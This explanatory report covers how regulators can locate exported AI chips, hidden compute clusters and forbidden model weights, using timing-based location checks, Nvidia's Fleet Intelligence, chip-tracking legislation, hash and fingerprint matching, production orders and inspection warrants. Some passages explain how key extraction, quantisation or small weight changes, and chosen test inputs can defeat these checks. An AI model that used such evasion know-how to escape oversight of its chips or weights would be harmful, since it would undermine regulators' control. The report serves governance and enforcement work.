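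Splitting the cluster also limits what one successful inspection can achieve. The US export rule of November 2026 counts linked data centres together, but inspectors who find one of ten sites will have found only 75 chips. The most useful evidence at that site may be the network equipment, because its settings could identify the other nine.

### How timing a chip's reply limits its location

Delay-based location verification tests whether a chip whose identity the regulator knows could be where its owner claims. It depends on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

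The manufacturer builds a secret number, called a private key, into each chip. The chip can sign messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that a signature came from that chip. According to Transformer, modern AI chips already have a similar feature.

To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known address sends it a random number. The chip signs the number and sends it back. The signature proves which chip replied, and the random number proves that the chip did not prepare the reply in advance. The server measures how long the exchange took.

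Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. The signal has to go to the chip and back, so the greatest possible distance is:

maximum distance = (round-trip time ÷ 2) × 200 km per millisecond

A reply that arrives after 10 milliseconds therefore means the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres from the server, measured along the fibre. The true distance is probably shorter, because the chip takes time to sign the number and cables rarely run in a straight line. A very cautious regulator would use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and get a limit of 1,500 kilometres.

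Suppose an exporter says a chip is in Malaysia, and a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a signed reply from the chip in 10 milliseconds. The chip must then be within 1,000 kilometres of the server, which rules out mainland China and Hainan, both more than 1,500 kilometres away. The chip could still be outside Malaysia, because Singapore and most of Sumatra are also within that distance. A faster reply, or quick replies to servers in several cities, would narrow the area. If the chip instead answered a server in Hong Kong within 3 milliseconds, it would have to be within 300 kilometres of Hong Kong, and the exporter's statement would be false.

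Slow replies are much less informative. A reply that takes 60 milliseconds may come from a chip 6,000 kilometres away or from one across the street on a congested network. The method can show that a chip is near a server, which rules out other locations, but it can't show that a chip is far away.

It also can't supply a street address. Two buildings 100 metres apart differ by about one microsecond in round-trip time, and ordinary network equipment causes far larger variations. Even an extraordinarily fast reply, taking a tenth of a millisecond, only places the chip within 10 kilometres, which in a big city could include dozens of data centres. Wccftech reports that Nvidia's version of the technology indicates which country a chip is operating in, and that is about as much precision as anyone should expect. GPS would be more precise, but Transformer notes that its signals are too weak to get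 through a data centre's walls and are easy to fake.

A chip's failure to reply at all proves very little. The chip may be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or behind a firewall, or its owner may never have installed the software. That failure is more useful if the law or a licence requires the owner to keep the chip reachable, because the owner is then in breach wherever the chip is, and officials have a reason to visit its last known address.

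The main security problem, according to Scher and Thiergart, is that anyone who extracted a chip's key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. They think chips probably need better protection against tampering before governments can rely on the method to check one another. It may well be good enough already against a distributor who resells chips and hopes that nobody checks.

There is little public evidence from real tests. Transformer reports that a demonstration on H100s succeeded using servers from Google's ordinary cloud service as the trusted servers, and TRT World reports that Nvidia demonstrated its own version privately. Neither report gives the margin of error for the chips' locations or the tests' failure rate. The best available numbers are for cost. IAPS estimated that the world would need 100 to 500 trusted servers at about $25,000 each per year, for a yearly total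 of $2.5 million to $12.5 million. This is very little compared with the value of the chips, and the demonstration on Google's cloud suggests that governments could rent existing servers for less.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its location software in 2025 as part of Fleet Intelligence, a service that helps companies monitor large numbers of chips. The customer installs a program on each server. Nvidia says the program sends measurements to a cloud service and uses cryptography to check the integrity of the chips. According to TRT World, the location feature compares how long messages take to travel between the chips and servers that Nvidia runs.

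The service was optional at first. Tom's Hardware pointed out that this might limit its value against smugglers, who have a strong reason not to install it.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence service. Nvidia described the service as a way for customers to verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits. It said the service already covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and that Nvidia would continue to visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still there.

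This will give BIS something to audit at companies that might otherwise have kept only a delivery note. But Nvidia has sold millions of data-centre chips, so 100,000 is a small share. The requirement does not apply to American companies or to foreign buyers that are not neoclouds. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia has also not disclosed how it will enforce this or what will happen to companies that ignore it.

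Older chips are another gap. Converge Digest reports that Fleet Intelligence can monitor Nvidia's Hopper chips, which include the H100, but that its cryptographic identity check works only on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The demonstration that Transformer describes suggests that H100s can support such a check, so Nvidia may be able to add it. Until Nvidia does, the service can show that a server reports eight H100s but cannot prove which eight they are.

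Fleet Intelligence is most likely to help find a hidden cluster by ruling out chips that are elsewhere. If a company bought 5,000 chips and can verify where 4,250 of them are, investigators can concentrate on the remaining 750. US officials may need a court order to get the location records, because it is unsettled whether the Fourth Amendment protects a chip's location data as it can protect a phone's.

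### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to requiring some form of tracking for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a companion bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. The case gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026).

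By November the Senate had included the bill in its version of the annual defence bill. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved its inclusion in the final version. *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) cites unnamed sources who said he was the last lawmaker who had to agree. Congress still had to pass the defence bill, as it has every year for half a century.

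The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. This requirement is looser than much of the debate suggests, because a 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee allowed regular on-site audits or certificates from certain American companies as alternatives to timing a chip's replies. A regulator could therefore meet the requirement for "chip security mechanisms" by sending someone to count the chips. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chip makers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, which could provide valuable leads.

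The June 2026 House text (House Rules Committee, 2026) applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, and gives the Commerce Department a year to impose the requirement. If the final law keeps that wording, it would not cover an H100 that stays in Virginia, and it would also seem to leave out chips already abroad unless they are moved or transferred. CBO (2026), Congress's budget office, estimated that the bill would require ten more full-time employees at BIS and cost $12 million between 2026 and 2031. That would be enough staff to process many reports, but too few to visit many data centres.

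The chip industry's main objection has been that tracking may not work. In March 2026 its trade association, the SIA, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Foster, who helped write the technical provisions, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement them. He admitted that they had never put this in writing. His account would be weak evidence on its own because he sponsors the bill. Nvidia's announcement two weeks later is much stronger evidence, because the company could hardly require customers to use a technology it considered infeasible. "Untested" is still a fair description of the technology's resistance to customers determined to cheat.

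A second complaint was that an early version of the bill allowed only 180 days, while major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. James Petrie, a computer security expert at the Future of Life Institute, replied that Nvidia's chips already contain the necessary key, and one IAPS estimate was that the work could take as little as six months. The House text sets a one-year deadline, which further weakens the objection.

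Some opponents worry more about lost sales than about engineering. If foreign customers regard American chips as surveillance devices, they may buy from Huawei or another Chinese company, whose chips the US government cannot track. In 2025, Transformer judged Huawei to be far behind in both quality and scale, but this worry will be harder to dismiss if that gap closes.

China's cybersecurity regulator has raised the same worry from the customer's side, questioning Nvidia about whether location features could act as backdoors that give the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia denies this and says its chips have no kill switch. Delay-based verification needs neither a backdoor nor a kill switch, since the chip only has to sign a random number, which reveals nothing to the server about the data the chip is processing. According to Converge Digest, Nvidia has also published the source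 code of the Fleet Intelligence program, which can read information but not change a server's settings. These are good answers to the charge of sabotage, but a government may still object to an American company knowing where its chips are and how hard they are working.

### The invented case

In the invented case, timing the chips' replies would not help the regulator choose among the 40 buildings if they are all in the same country. The operator is hiding the cluster and would probably not let the chips reply anyway. But the regulator can legally obtain electricity records. Suppose it searches them for buildings with an unexplained steady load of about 1 MW and finds five.

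How much this helps depends on the error rates, which also have to be invented. Suppose the check would flag the right building 80 percent of the time and any other building 10 percent of the time. Each of the 40 buildings started with a 2.5 percent chance of holding the cluster. Each of the five flagged buildings now has a chance of about 17 percent. The other 35 each have a chance of less than half a percent, but there is still about a 16 percent chance that one of them holds the cluster, so the regulator can't rule them out.

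A delivery driver who remembered unloading two dozen racks at one of the five would make a much bigger difference. If the regulator were ten times as likely to hear such a story about the right building as about a wrong one, the chance that the cluster was in that building would rise to about two in three. If no driver comes forward, each of the five buildings still has a one in six chance of holding the cluster, and the regulator has no good reason to prefer any of them. It knows even less about the forbidden copy of the model, which has no serial number and uses no electricity while it sits on a drive.

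## Locating model weights, or ordering their holder to produce them

Delivery records and electricity data can lead a regulator to a hidden cluster, but they are little help in finding a copy of a model on an unplugged drive. The regulator can still search for the file and try to recognise it, or it can order whoever has the file to hand it over or disclose where it is. To issue such an order, the regulator needs someone to address it to but doesn't need to know where the file is.

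### Why weights are harder to find than chips

The two-terabyte model in the invented case would take up less space if the operator stored each weight less precisely, which engineers call quantisation. The size of the file is:

size in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Storing the trillion weights at 8 bits each instead of 16 shrinks the file to 1 terabyte, and using 4 bits shrinks it to half a terabyte. Quantised models usually perform a little worse, but often not by enough to matter. The 4-bit version would take about seven minutes to copy over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, and one of the largest data-centre drives could hold 200 copies. It is also easier to run, because it fits in the memory of one server with eight H100s.

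Copying a model, unlike stealing a chip, leaves nothing missing. The holder of the copy can encrypt it, so that it looks like random data to anyone without the key, or split it into pieces stored in different countries.

The best evidence of where a copy is may therefore be a record of the copying, such as an access log, a backup schedule or a log of an unusually large transfer. Developers have one less reason to keep such records now that BIS has removed the export control on weights.

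### Recognising an exact copy

Inspectors can check whether a suspicious file is a copy of a forbidden model by comparing the two files' cryptographic hashes, which are short codes that a program calculates from a file's contents. SHA-256, a common standard, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any size. Nobody is known to have found two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so a match makes it practically certain that the file is an exact copy. The inspectors need only the forbidden model's hash, so the regulator doesn't have to keep a dangerous model to search for it.

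A hash can also show which model a cooperative operator is running. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which secure hardware hashes the weights once at startup and refers to that hash in a signed statement about each output. Scher and Thiergart suggest using similar hardware to confirm that an operator uses the same model it submits for testing.

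Hashes cannot be used to recognise near-copies, because changing a single bit of a file produces a completely different hash. An operator could defeat the check by altering one weight by an amount too small to affect the model. Quantising the model, encrypting it, training it a little further or even saving it in another format would also change the hash. Inspectors can therefore treat a match as close to conclusive, but can infer very little from the lack of one.

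### Recognising an altered copy

Researchers have developed several ways to recognise a model after someone has changed it. One method, from Thakur and Khoury's *Training Leaves Traces* (2026), compares two models' weights directly. It multiplies together the weights in each block of each model, subtracts a pattern that independently trained models share, and measures how similar the remainders are. Related models score close to 1 and unrelated ones close to 0.

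They tested the method on 45 pairs of small language models. Some pairs were related through further training, quantisation or the removal of some weights, and every related pair scored higher than every unrelated pair. The method also correctly separated three public descendants of Meta's LLaMA-2 from seven unrelated public models with the same design. Rearranging the weights without changing the model's behaviour defeated some simpler comparisons but not this one.

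These results are impressive, but the model in the invented case is more than 30,000 times larger than the small models, which had about 30 million weights each. The method works only if both models have the same number of blocks and the same width, and it can't show which of two related models came first. It also needs a reference copy of the forbidden model, which the developer would have to supply.

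The size of the comparison group limits how much statistical confidence a match can give. Thakur and Khoury count two models as related if they score higher than any of a group of unrelated models. With *n* independently trained models in the group, the method guarantees a false-match rate of no more than 1 in *n* + 1. Seven models would guarantee a rate of no more than 1 in 8, and guaranteeing 1 in 100 would take 99 models. Few developers train models with a trillion weights, so there may not be 99 of the same design to compare. A score near 1 would still be strong evidence if every unrelated model scored near 0, but an expert witness would have trouble quantifying its strength.

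Other methods have had mixed results:

- *AttnDiff* (2026) tested 36 models derived from a LLaMA-2 model and 33 unrelated ones. At one setting it caught all 36, but only 82 percent of the models it flagged were really related. This means it wrongly flagged about eight of the 33 unrelated models.
- *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) matched all 76 modified models in its main test to the right one of six families. Inspectors would have a harder task, because the file they found might not belong to any family they knew.
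- *Who Built This Model?* (2026) used more than 110 pairs of public models to distinguish models built from the same base from models that merely belong to the same series. A regulator would need this distinction if a developer had both a forbidden model and a lawful one from the same series.

Operators could also dispute a match by challenging the fingerprinting method. *SELF* (2025) describes how carefully choosing the inputs to an earlier method raised the similarity score of two unrelated models from 28 to 95 percent, without changing either model. A regulator should therefore fix its test inputs before the inspection, or use a method that needs no inputs.

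Sometimes inspectors can send a model questions but can't see its weights. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number between 1 and 100, and compared how often each answer came up. With the full set of questions, the equal error rate was 7.3 percent, meaning the test wrongly rejected 7.3 percent of genuine matches and wrongly accepted the same share of false ones. With only about 120 answers per model, the rate was 10.6 percent. The test identified the right model family 59.5 percent of the time, against 18.4 percent by chance. Such a result is good enough to justify a closer look at a suspicious online service, but the error rates are too high for it to prove a violation.

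None of these methods can show that one model learned by imitating another. A developer can train a new model on a forbidden model's answers, which is called distillation. Thakur and Khoury's method correctly classifies the new model as unrelated because it inherited no weights. A legislature that wants to forbid imitations as well as copies has to say so in the rule.

### Why finding one copy does not rule out others

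Inspectors who identify a file as a model's weights have established that a copy is in that place, but not that it is the only copy. They can compare the number of chips in a building with the number the manufacturer sold to its owner, but they have no equivalent figure for copies of a model, because nobody issues a fixed number of them.

The same problem makes deletion hard to prove. A regulator can watch an operator wipe or shred a drive, but this accounts only for that drive. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes how the holder of a model can show that they have altered it to remove certain information. The method uses a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the data. The paper does not try to prove that the earlier version is gone, because an archived copy may remain on the device. It notes that secure deletion often requires trusted hardware.

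Trusted hardware can help if the developer sets it up before making any copies. If every copy outside the hardware is encrypted and the only key never leaves the hardware, destroying the key would make all those copies useless, including any the regulator had never found. But the scheme would fail if anyone ever made an unencrypted copy outside the hardware.

Another approach is to stop copies of the weights from leaving a data centre. Scher and Thiergart propose doing this with strong security and then monitoring the data centre closely. They also propose limiting the connections between groups of chips, for example by letting 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with anything outside the group. This is meant to prevent training across several sites while leaving enough capacity for the model to answer questions in text.

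A slow connection would also delay anyone trying to copy the weights. At 10 megabits per second, a one-terabyte file would take about nine days to transfer, so a monitor would have a reasonable chance of noticing. The site would also need physical searches, because an employee could still walk out with a drive. The regulator has to know about the site and install the controls before the first copy leaves, so this is a good safeguard for declared sites but can't help find a copy that is already missing.

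Baker and colleagues write that researchers have not yet solved the problem of checking which models a chip is using when someone tries to disguise them. For now, even inspectors who have reached the right server may need the operator's cooperation to find out what is on it.

### Ordering the holder to produce the weights

A production order requires a person or company to hand over information it controls, wherever that information is. In the United States this is usually a subpoena, which covers material in the recipient's "possession, custody, or control". A company can control a file on someone else's computer if it has the right to get it back. In *Marc Rich & Co. v. United States* (1983), a federal appeals court upheld a contempt order against a Swiss company that had refused to produce records it kept in Switzerland.

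Subpoenas are also easier to justify than searches. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency's demand is generally lawful if the agency has authority to make the inquiry, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't need probable cause, partly because the recipient can object in court before handing anything over. The main weakness of a subpoena is that the recipient therefore learns of the investigation while it still has the files.

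A regulator would usually do better to ask a company for records of its weights than for the weights themselves. If it received the weights, it would have to guard another copy of a dangerous model, and the company might still keep one. The records would include a sworn list of every place where the company stores weights, the hash of each file, and the access and backup logs. The logs are especially useful because they may show copies that the list leaves out.

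### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

In 2013, a US judge issued a warrant requiring Microsoft to hand over emails from a customer's account in a drug investigation. The emails were on a server in Dublin. The judge issued the warrant under the Stored Communications Act, which governs when communications and cloud companies must disclose their customers' data. Microsoft argued that the Act did not apply to data in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails without leaving the United States.

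A federal appeals court agreed with Microsoft in 2016 because it considered the invasion of privacy to take place where the data was. The case reached the Supreme Court, but in March 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to disclose data in their possession, custody or control, whether inside or outside the United States. The government then obtained a new warrant, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

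The CLOUD Act applies to companies that are subject to US jurisdiction and provide electronic communications, or computer storage and processing. These include the large American cloud companies, and foreign ones with strong enough ties to the United States. The Act covers only data they hold for customers, so it probably does not cover a laboratory's own weights on its own servers, even if the laboratory's chatbot makes it a provider for other purposes. An ordinary subpoena to the laboratory would cover those weights.

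The Act matters more when a laboratory keeps its weights in another company's cloud. Investigators would usually get a warrant, which requires probable cause that the account contains evidence of a crime. The warrant can identify the account instead of a building, so investigators don't need to know which data centre holds the file. Before getting the warrant, they can require the provider to preserve the account's contents for 90 days, and can renew the request once. This preserves one copy but doesn't stop the customer from making others.

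Cloud companies may not know which of a customer's files are weights. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud* that providers have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware, but can't check more detailed facts about the work without access to the customer's code and data. A provider could probably tell investigators which accounts rent many AI chips. But if the customer has encrypted the weights with its own key, the provider can only hand over an unreadable file.

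### The EU's e-Evidence Regulation

Since 18 August 2026, a judge in one EU country has been able to order a cloud company based or represented in another to produce a customer's data, wherever the data is stored. According to EUR-Lex's *Electronic evidence in criminal proceedings*, the company normally has 10 days to comply, or eight hours in an emergency, and risks a fine of up to 2 percent of its worldwide turnover. It can object that the order conflicts with the law of a country outside the EU. Mondaq's *EU E-Evidence* (2026) notes that the rules can cover American companies with no office or servers in Europe, but that having a website Europeans can open is not enough to bring a company under them.

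The regulation applies only in criminal cases. Breaches of the AI Act normally lead to administrative fines, so the AI Office could not use the regulation to enforce the Act. The text published by the Council of the EU sets conditions that depend on the kind of data. Weights would probably be "content data", which it defines as data in any digital format other than subscriber and traffic data. An order for content data generally requires an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. An order for subscriber data, which includes a customer's billing details and geographic address, can be for any criminal offence. Prosecutors investigating a less serious offence could get a customer's address this way, but generally not the weights.

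The regulation probably does not cover weights that a laboratory keeps on its own servers. It covers data "pertaining to" communications, storage and similar services, and the order normally has to name a user or account. A prosecutor could argue that the weights behind a chatbot pertain to the chatbot service, but no user's account contains them. The argument for covering the weights is much stronger if the laboratory rents storage from a cloud company, because the laboratory is then the user.

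The authorities should normally send the order to the service provider that controls the data. If approaching that provider might harm the investigation, they can send the order straight to the company storing the data and tell it not to inform its customer. They can also order that company to preserve the data for 60 days, and extend this by 30 days.

| Order | Whom it binds | Weights on a laboratory's own servers | Weights in another company's cloud | Main limit |
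|---|---|---|---|---|
| US subpoena | People and companies under US jurisdiction | Yes | Yes, if sent to the laboratory | The recipient may lie or delete files |
| US warrant to a provider, under the CLOUD Act | Communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction | Probably not | Yes | Investigators must identify an account and normally show probable cause |
| European Production Order | Communications, cloud and similar providers serving the EU | Probably not | Probably | Criminal cases only, usually with a three-year maximum sentence |

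### Whether a company can refuse to incriminate itself

An order to list every hidden copy of a model requires the company to help prove the case against it. In the United States, the company can't refuse on that ground, because the Fifth Amendment privilege against self-incrimination protects individuals, not corporations. Under *United States v. Kordel* (1970), a corporation must appoint someone who can answer written questions put to it without incriminating themselves.

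Employees still have their own privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court held in *Braswell v. United States* (1988) that someone in charge of a company's records must produce them even if this would incriminate him. But in *Curcio v. United States* (1957), it held that a union official who had failed to produce the union's books could refuse to testify about where they were. A regulator should therefore address its order to the company and let the company choose who answers, because an engineer who hid the weights may lawfully refuse to say where they are.

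EU law gives companies a limited privilege against self-incrimination. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that a company must answer factual questions and produce documents but need not admit a violation. An order to list every place where a company stores model weights would probably be acceptable, but an order to list its illegal copies might not be. English law also lets companies claim the privilege, although Parliament can remove it by statute.

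### The invented case

Suppose the regulator searches one of the 40 buildings and finds a half-terabyte file. The operator has quantised the forbidden model to 4 bits, so the file's hash does not match the original's. Experts compare the weights with a reference copy from the developer and find that the two are almost certainly related. This is good evidence of a violation, but other copies could be in the remaining 39 buildings or in an employee's bag.

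The regulator knows who the operator is, so it can use a production order without having to choose among the buildings. If the buildings are in the United States and a statute grants subpoena power, the regulator can require the operator to list every place where it keeps AI chips or model weights. Before serving the order, the regulator should preserve any cloud accounts and ask landlords for their records, because the operator could copy the quantised model in seven minutes once it receives the order.

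An honest answer would give the regulator the address. If the operator lies, the regulator won't have the weights, but the operator may have committed a separate crime, because knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency is an offence. The lie may also help the regulator find the weights. If a landlord's records show that the operator rents a room it left off its list, the regulator has a reason to suspect that particular room, whereas before it had no reason to suspect any one of the 40 buildings more than the others.

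An order to produce the weights fails if the regulator doesn't know who has the copy, for example after an anonymous theft. A cloud company can't search for the account of someone the authorities can't identify, and a recital published by the Council of the EU (2023) excuses providers in that position. The EU regulation does allow orders that name no user if their only purpose is to identify one from data such as an internet address. US judges can sometimes authorise a remote search of a computer whose location someone has concealed, under Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. Both methods require the thief to have left some trace online, and a thief who carried the weights out on a drive may not have left one.

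## Choosing between consent, an administrative warrant and a criminal warrant

A production order warns the operator about the investigation and depends on an honest answer. If the regulator can't count on an honest answer, it has to send inspectors into a building. In the United States, an agency would normally ask for consent first. If the occupant refused, the agency could apply for an administrative warrant, although it might not need one if the business was in a closely regulated industry. A criminal search warrant is the most demanding option.

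Being able to name a building is different from suspecting it. An agency with a list of 40 addresses can name every building on it, even if it has no reason to suspect one more than another.

| Route | What the agency must show | Must it suspect the particular site? | Must it name the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Voluntary agreement from someone with authority over the space | No | Not always, because an operator can agree to inspections of all its sites |
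| Administrative warrant | The site fits a neutral inspection plan, or specific evidence points to a violation there | Not if the plan selected it | Yes |
| Entry without a warrant in a closely regulated industry | A statute sets adequate limits on inspections | No | Not to a judge, but the statute must limit inspectors' choice of sites |
| Criminal search warrant | Probable cause to believe that evidence of a crime is there | Yes | Yes |
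| Emergency entry | An urgent need that leaves no time for a warrant | Usually | Not to a judge, but officials must know where to go |

### Who can consent for a data centre

Most businesses let inspectors in when asked. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc* (1978), a Supreme Court case about workplace-safety inspections, the government could not point to any widespread pattern of refusal. But people seem to refuse more often when they know they can. Justice Tom Clark gave figures for two cities in his dissent in the Supreme Court's *See v. City of Seattle* (1967). In San Francisco, where the law required residents to admit inspectors, they refused fewer than ten times in a year. In Portland, Oregon, where home inspections were voluntary, residents refused 2,540 of 16,171 requests, or about one in six. A company hiding a cluster has a much stronger reason to refuse than most householders.

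Consent also has to come from someone with the authority to give it. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the manager of a San Francisco apartment building let housing inspectors into the shared areas, but the city did not claim that this allowed them into the ground-floor rooms Roland Camara rented. The Supreme Court had already held that a landlord could not consent to a search of a tenant's house (*Chapman v. United States*, 1961), nor a hotel clerk to a search of a guest's room (*Stoner v. California*, 1964).

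A landlord who rents out data-centre space is probably in the same position. The landlord can show inspectors the corridors, the cooling plant and the electricity meters, but probably can't consent to a search of a tenant's locked server cage, even if the lease lets the landlord in for repairs. A cloud company that owns its servers can let inspectors count them, but it may not be able to consent to a search of its customers' files.

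Even a tour of the shared areas can help, because separate meters may show which tenant is using a megawatt. Employees can also describe what they see at work. The Supreme Court said in *Barlow's* that they are free to report violations, but that this does not entitle officials to enter and look for themselves.

### Consent as a condition of a licence

A legislature can require businesses to agree to inspections when they apply for a licence. Kansas does this for kennels. Its law treats an application as consent, lets the state revoke the licence of an owner who refuses an inspection, and charges $200 if nobody makes the premises available within 30 minutes. Scott Johnson, who trains bird dogs at his home, challenged the law. Despite the consent clause, the federal appeals court in *Johnson v. Smith* (10th Cir. 2024) still asked whether the inspections were reasonable, and it sent the case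 back to the trial court for more evidence.

An AI licensing law that declared that every applicant had consented to any search could face the same challenge. Inspections before a business opens are probably safer, because the Supreme Court said in *See* that it was not questioning licensing programmes that require them. An agency could therefore inspect a large cluster before allowing the operator to switch it on. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that Congress would have to pass a new law before a federal agency could license AI models, and the same is probably true of clusters.

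A licence condition can cover undiscovered sites if it applies to "any premises where the licensee keeps AI chips". A licensee would then be in breach if it refused to let inspectors into a newly discovered site.

### How a neutral plan replaces suspicion

In November 1963, inspectors tried three times to enter Camara's rooms, and he refused each time because they had no warrant. San Francisco prosecuted him, but the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to refuse because, without a warrant, he could not tell whether the law required the inspection or what its limits were.

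But the Court said a judge could issue a warrant without evidence that Camara's rooms violated the housing code, as long as the rooms met reasonable standards for inspecting the area. Those standards could be based on the time since the last inspection, the type of building or the condition of the neighbourhood. Lawyers call a warrant issued on this basis an administrative warrant.

The Court contrasted these inspections with a search for stolen goods. The police cannot search a whole city in the hope of finding the goods, so they need probable cause for a particular building. A housing inspector wants every building to meet the code, and cannot see faulty wiring from the street. The public had also long accepted such inspections, which were not aimed at finding evidence of crime.

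A regulator looking for one missing batch of 750 chips is much like the police looking for stolen goods, while one that regularly checks every large computing site in a region is more like a housing inspector. Both regulators might visit the same 40 buildings, but they would have chosen them for different reasons. An agency that hopes to use administrative warrants should therefore have a general inspection programme running before it starts looking for a particular cluster.

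On the same day, in *See*, the Court extended the warrant requirement to businesses. A fire inspector on a routine canvass of Seattle had tried to enter a locked warehouse, and the city had convicted the owner for refusing. Clark complained in dissent that the Court had invented a "newfangled" warrant that a willing magistrate would rubber-stamp. His worry is reasonable, since a judge who doesn't have to find any suspicion may seem to have nothing to decide.

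*Barlow's* shows what the judge is supposed to check. In 1975, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) visited a plumbing and electrical business in Pocatello, Idaho. The company had come up in OSHA's selection process, and nobody had complained about it. Its president, Ferrol Barlow, turned the inspector away for not having a warrant.

The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 for Barlow. It said a warrant should show that the agency had chosen "a specific business" under a general plan with neutral criteria, such as the number of workers in each industry and how often the agency wants to inspect. OSHA had obtained a court order against Barlow, but its application did not describe such a plan or explain why his company was part of it. Courts later accepted random selection and high injury rates as neutral criteria, according to a Justice Department filing.

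An administrative warrant still has to name the site, because the particularity requirement applies to it too and the occupant needs to know that a judge has approved an inspection of that building. If inspectors could fill in the address when they arrived, they would be choosing the target themselves, which the neutral plan behind the warrant is meant to prevent. An agency with such a plan doesn't need a reason to suspect the building it inspects, but it still has to identify that building when it applies for the warrant.

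For AI compute, a plan might list every building in a region where computers use more than half a megawatt. It could require inspecting a random tenth of them each year, plus any whose electricity use was much higher than its declared chips could explain. An agency inspecting 40 buildings would need 40 addresses and probably 40 warrants, which is a lot of paperwork but feasible.

The Court said in *Barlow's* that an agency could obtain a warrant without warning the business, which preserves surprise. Surprise is important here because an operator could copy model weights elsewhere in minutes.

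### When an inspection looks like a criminal investigation

In May 2025, the US government asked a federal court in Texas for an administrative warrant to raid a business. Immigration officers wanted to search its locked rooms for people in the country unlawfully and investigate whether it regularly employed unauthorised workers. Magistrate Judge Andrew Edison refused the application (*In re Sealed Search Warrant Application*).

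Arnold & Porter's *People Are Not Documents* (2025) explains that Edison gave three reasons. He considered the search "inherently criminal" because the employer could face criminal penalties. He thought administrative warrants were for examining documents or hazards, not for finding people. He also thought the government had in effect asked for a general warrant.

A federal appeals court had approved a similar warrant in *Blackie's House of Beef v. Castillo* (1981), but that was five years before Congress introduced penalties for employers. According to the law blog Inside Privacy, Edison wondered whether the government had chosen an administrative warrant to avoid the particularity requirement. He rejected a second, similar application in June. Arnold & Porter note that he left open the possibility of a criminal warrant for specific suspects at a specific employer.

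His decision does not bind other judges, and his first reason seems too broad. In *Camara*, the Supreme Court acknowledged that cities enforced their housing codes through the criminal courts, but it still did not require suspicion of a particular home. The Court also held in *New York v. Burger* that an inspection scheme can be lawful even if police officers carry it out and find evidence of other crimes.

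The purpose of the search is a better test of which warrant is needed. In *Michigan v. Clifford* (1984), a case about a house fire, four justices said that officials who mainly want evidence of a crime need a criminal warrant. A regulator that already believes an operator has broken the law, and then writes an "inspection plan" covering that operator's 40 buildings, would probably need one. An administrative warrant is much more likely to be enough if the regulator counts chips at every site its existing plan selects, whoever runs them.

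Investigators can get a criminal warrant only if there is a crime to investigate, but criminal penalties make it easier to argue that an inspection is really a criminal search. One solution is to make failing to declare a cluster a civil violation and deliberately hiding one a crime. Inspectors could then check declarations under administrative warrants and leave evidence of deliberate hiding to criminal investigators.

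### Inspection without a warrant

In a few industries, inspectors don't need a warrant. The Supreme Court has allowed this for liquor sellers, gun dealers, mines and car junkyards. In *Burger*, the junkyard case, the inspectors were New York police officers who copied the identification numbers of vehicles and parts and found that some were stolen.

As the Tenth Circuit explains, the business must first belong to a closely regulated industry. The inspections must then meet the three conditions in *Burger*:

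1. The government has a substantial interest in regulating the industry.
2. Inspections without a warrant are necessary for the regulation to work.
3. The statute is an adequate substitute for a warrant, meaning that it tells owners to expect inspections and limits when inspectors come and what they examine.

New York's junkyard law met all three conditions. Stolen cars passed through junkyards quickly, so inspectors needed to arrive unannounced. The law allowed them to come only during business hours and to inspect only vehicles, parts and certain records.

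In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court emphasised how narrow this exception is. Los Angeles required hotels to show their guest registers to any police officer on demand. The Court held that hotels were not closely regulated, because running a hotel is not inherently dangerous and hotels' licensing rules and basic standards are like those most businesses face. The law also did not limit which hotels police could inspect or how often.

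*Patel* also held that a hotel owner must have a chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before facing a penalty for refusing. The police can guard the register in the meantime. Guarding a data centre's doors would stop an operator from removing chips, but it wouldn't stop anyone from copying weights over the network. A statute that provides for review would therefore need a way to freeze the data during the review.

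Even when inspectors don't need a warrant, they may not be allowed to force their way in. In *Colonnade Catering Corp. v. United States* (1970), federal agents broke the lock on a liquor storeroom. The Court held that they should not have, because the statute only let the government fine an owner who refused entry. Officials facing a locked server cage could therefore still need to go to court.

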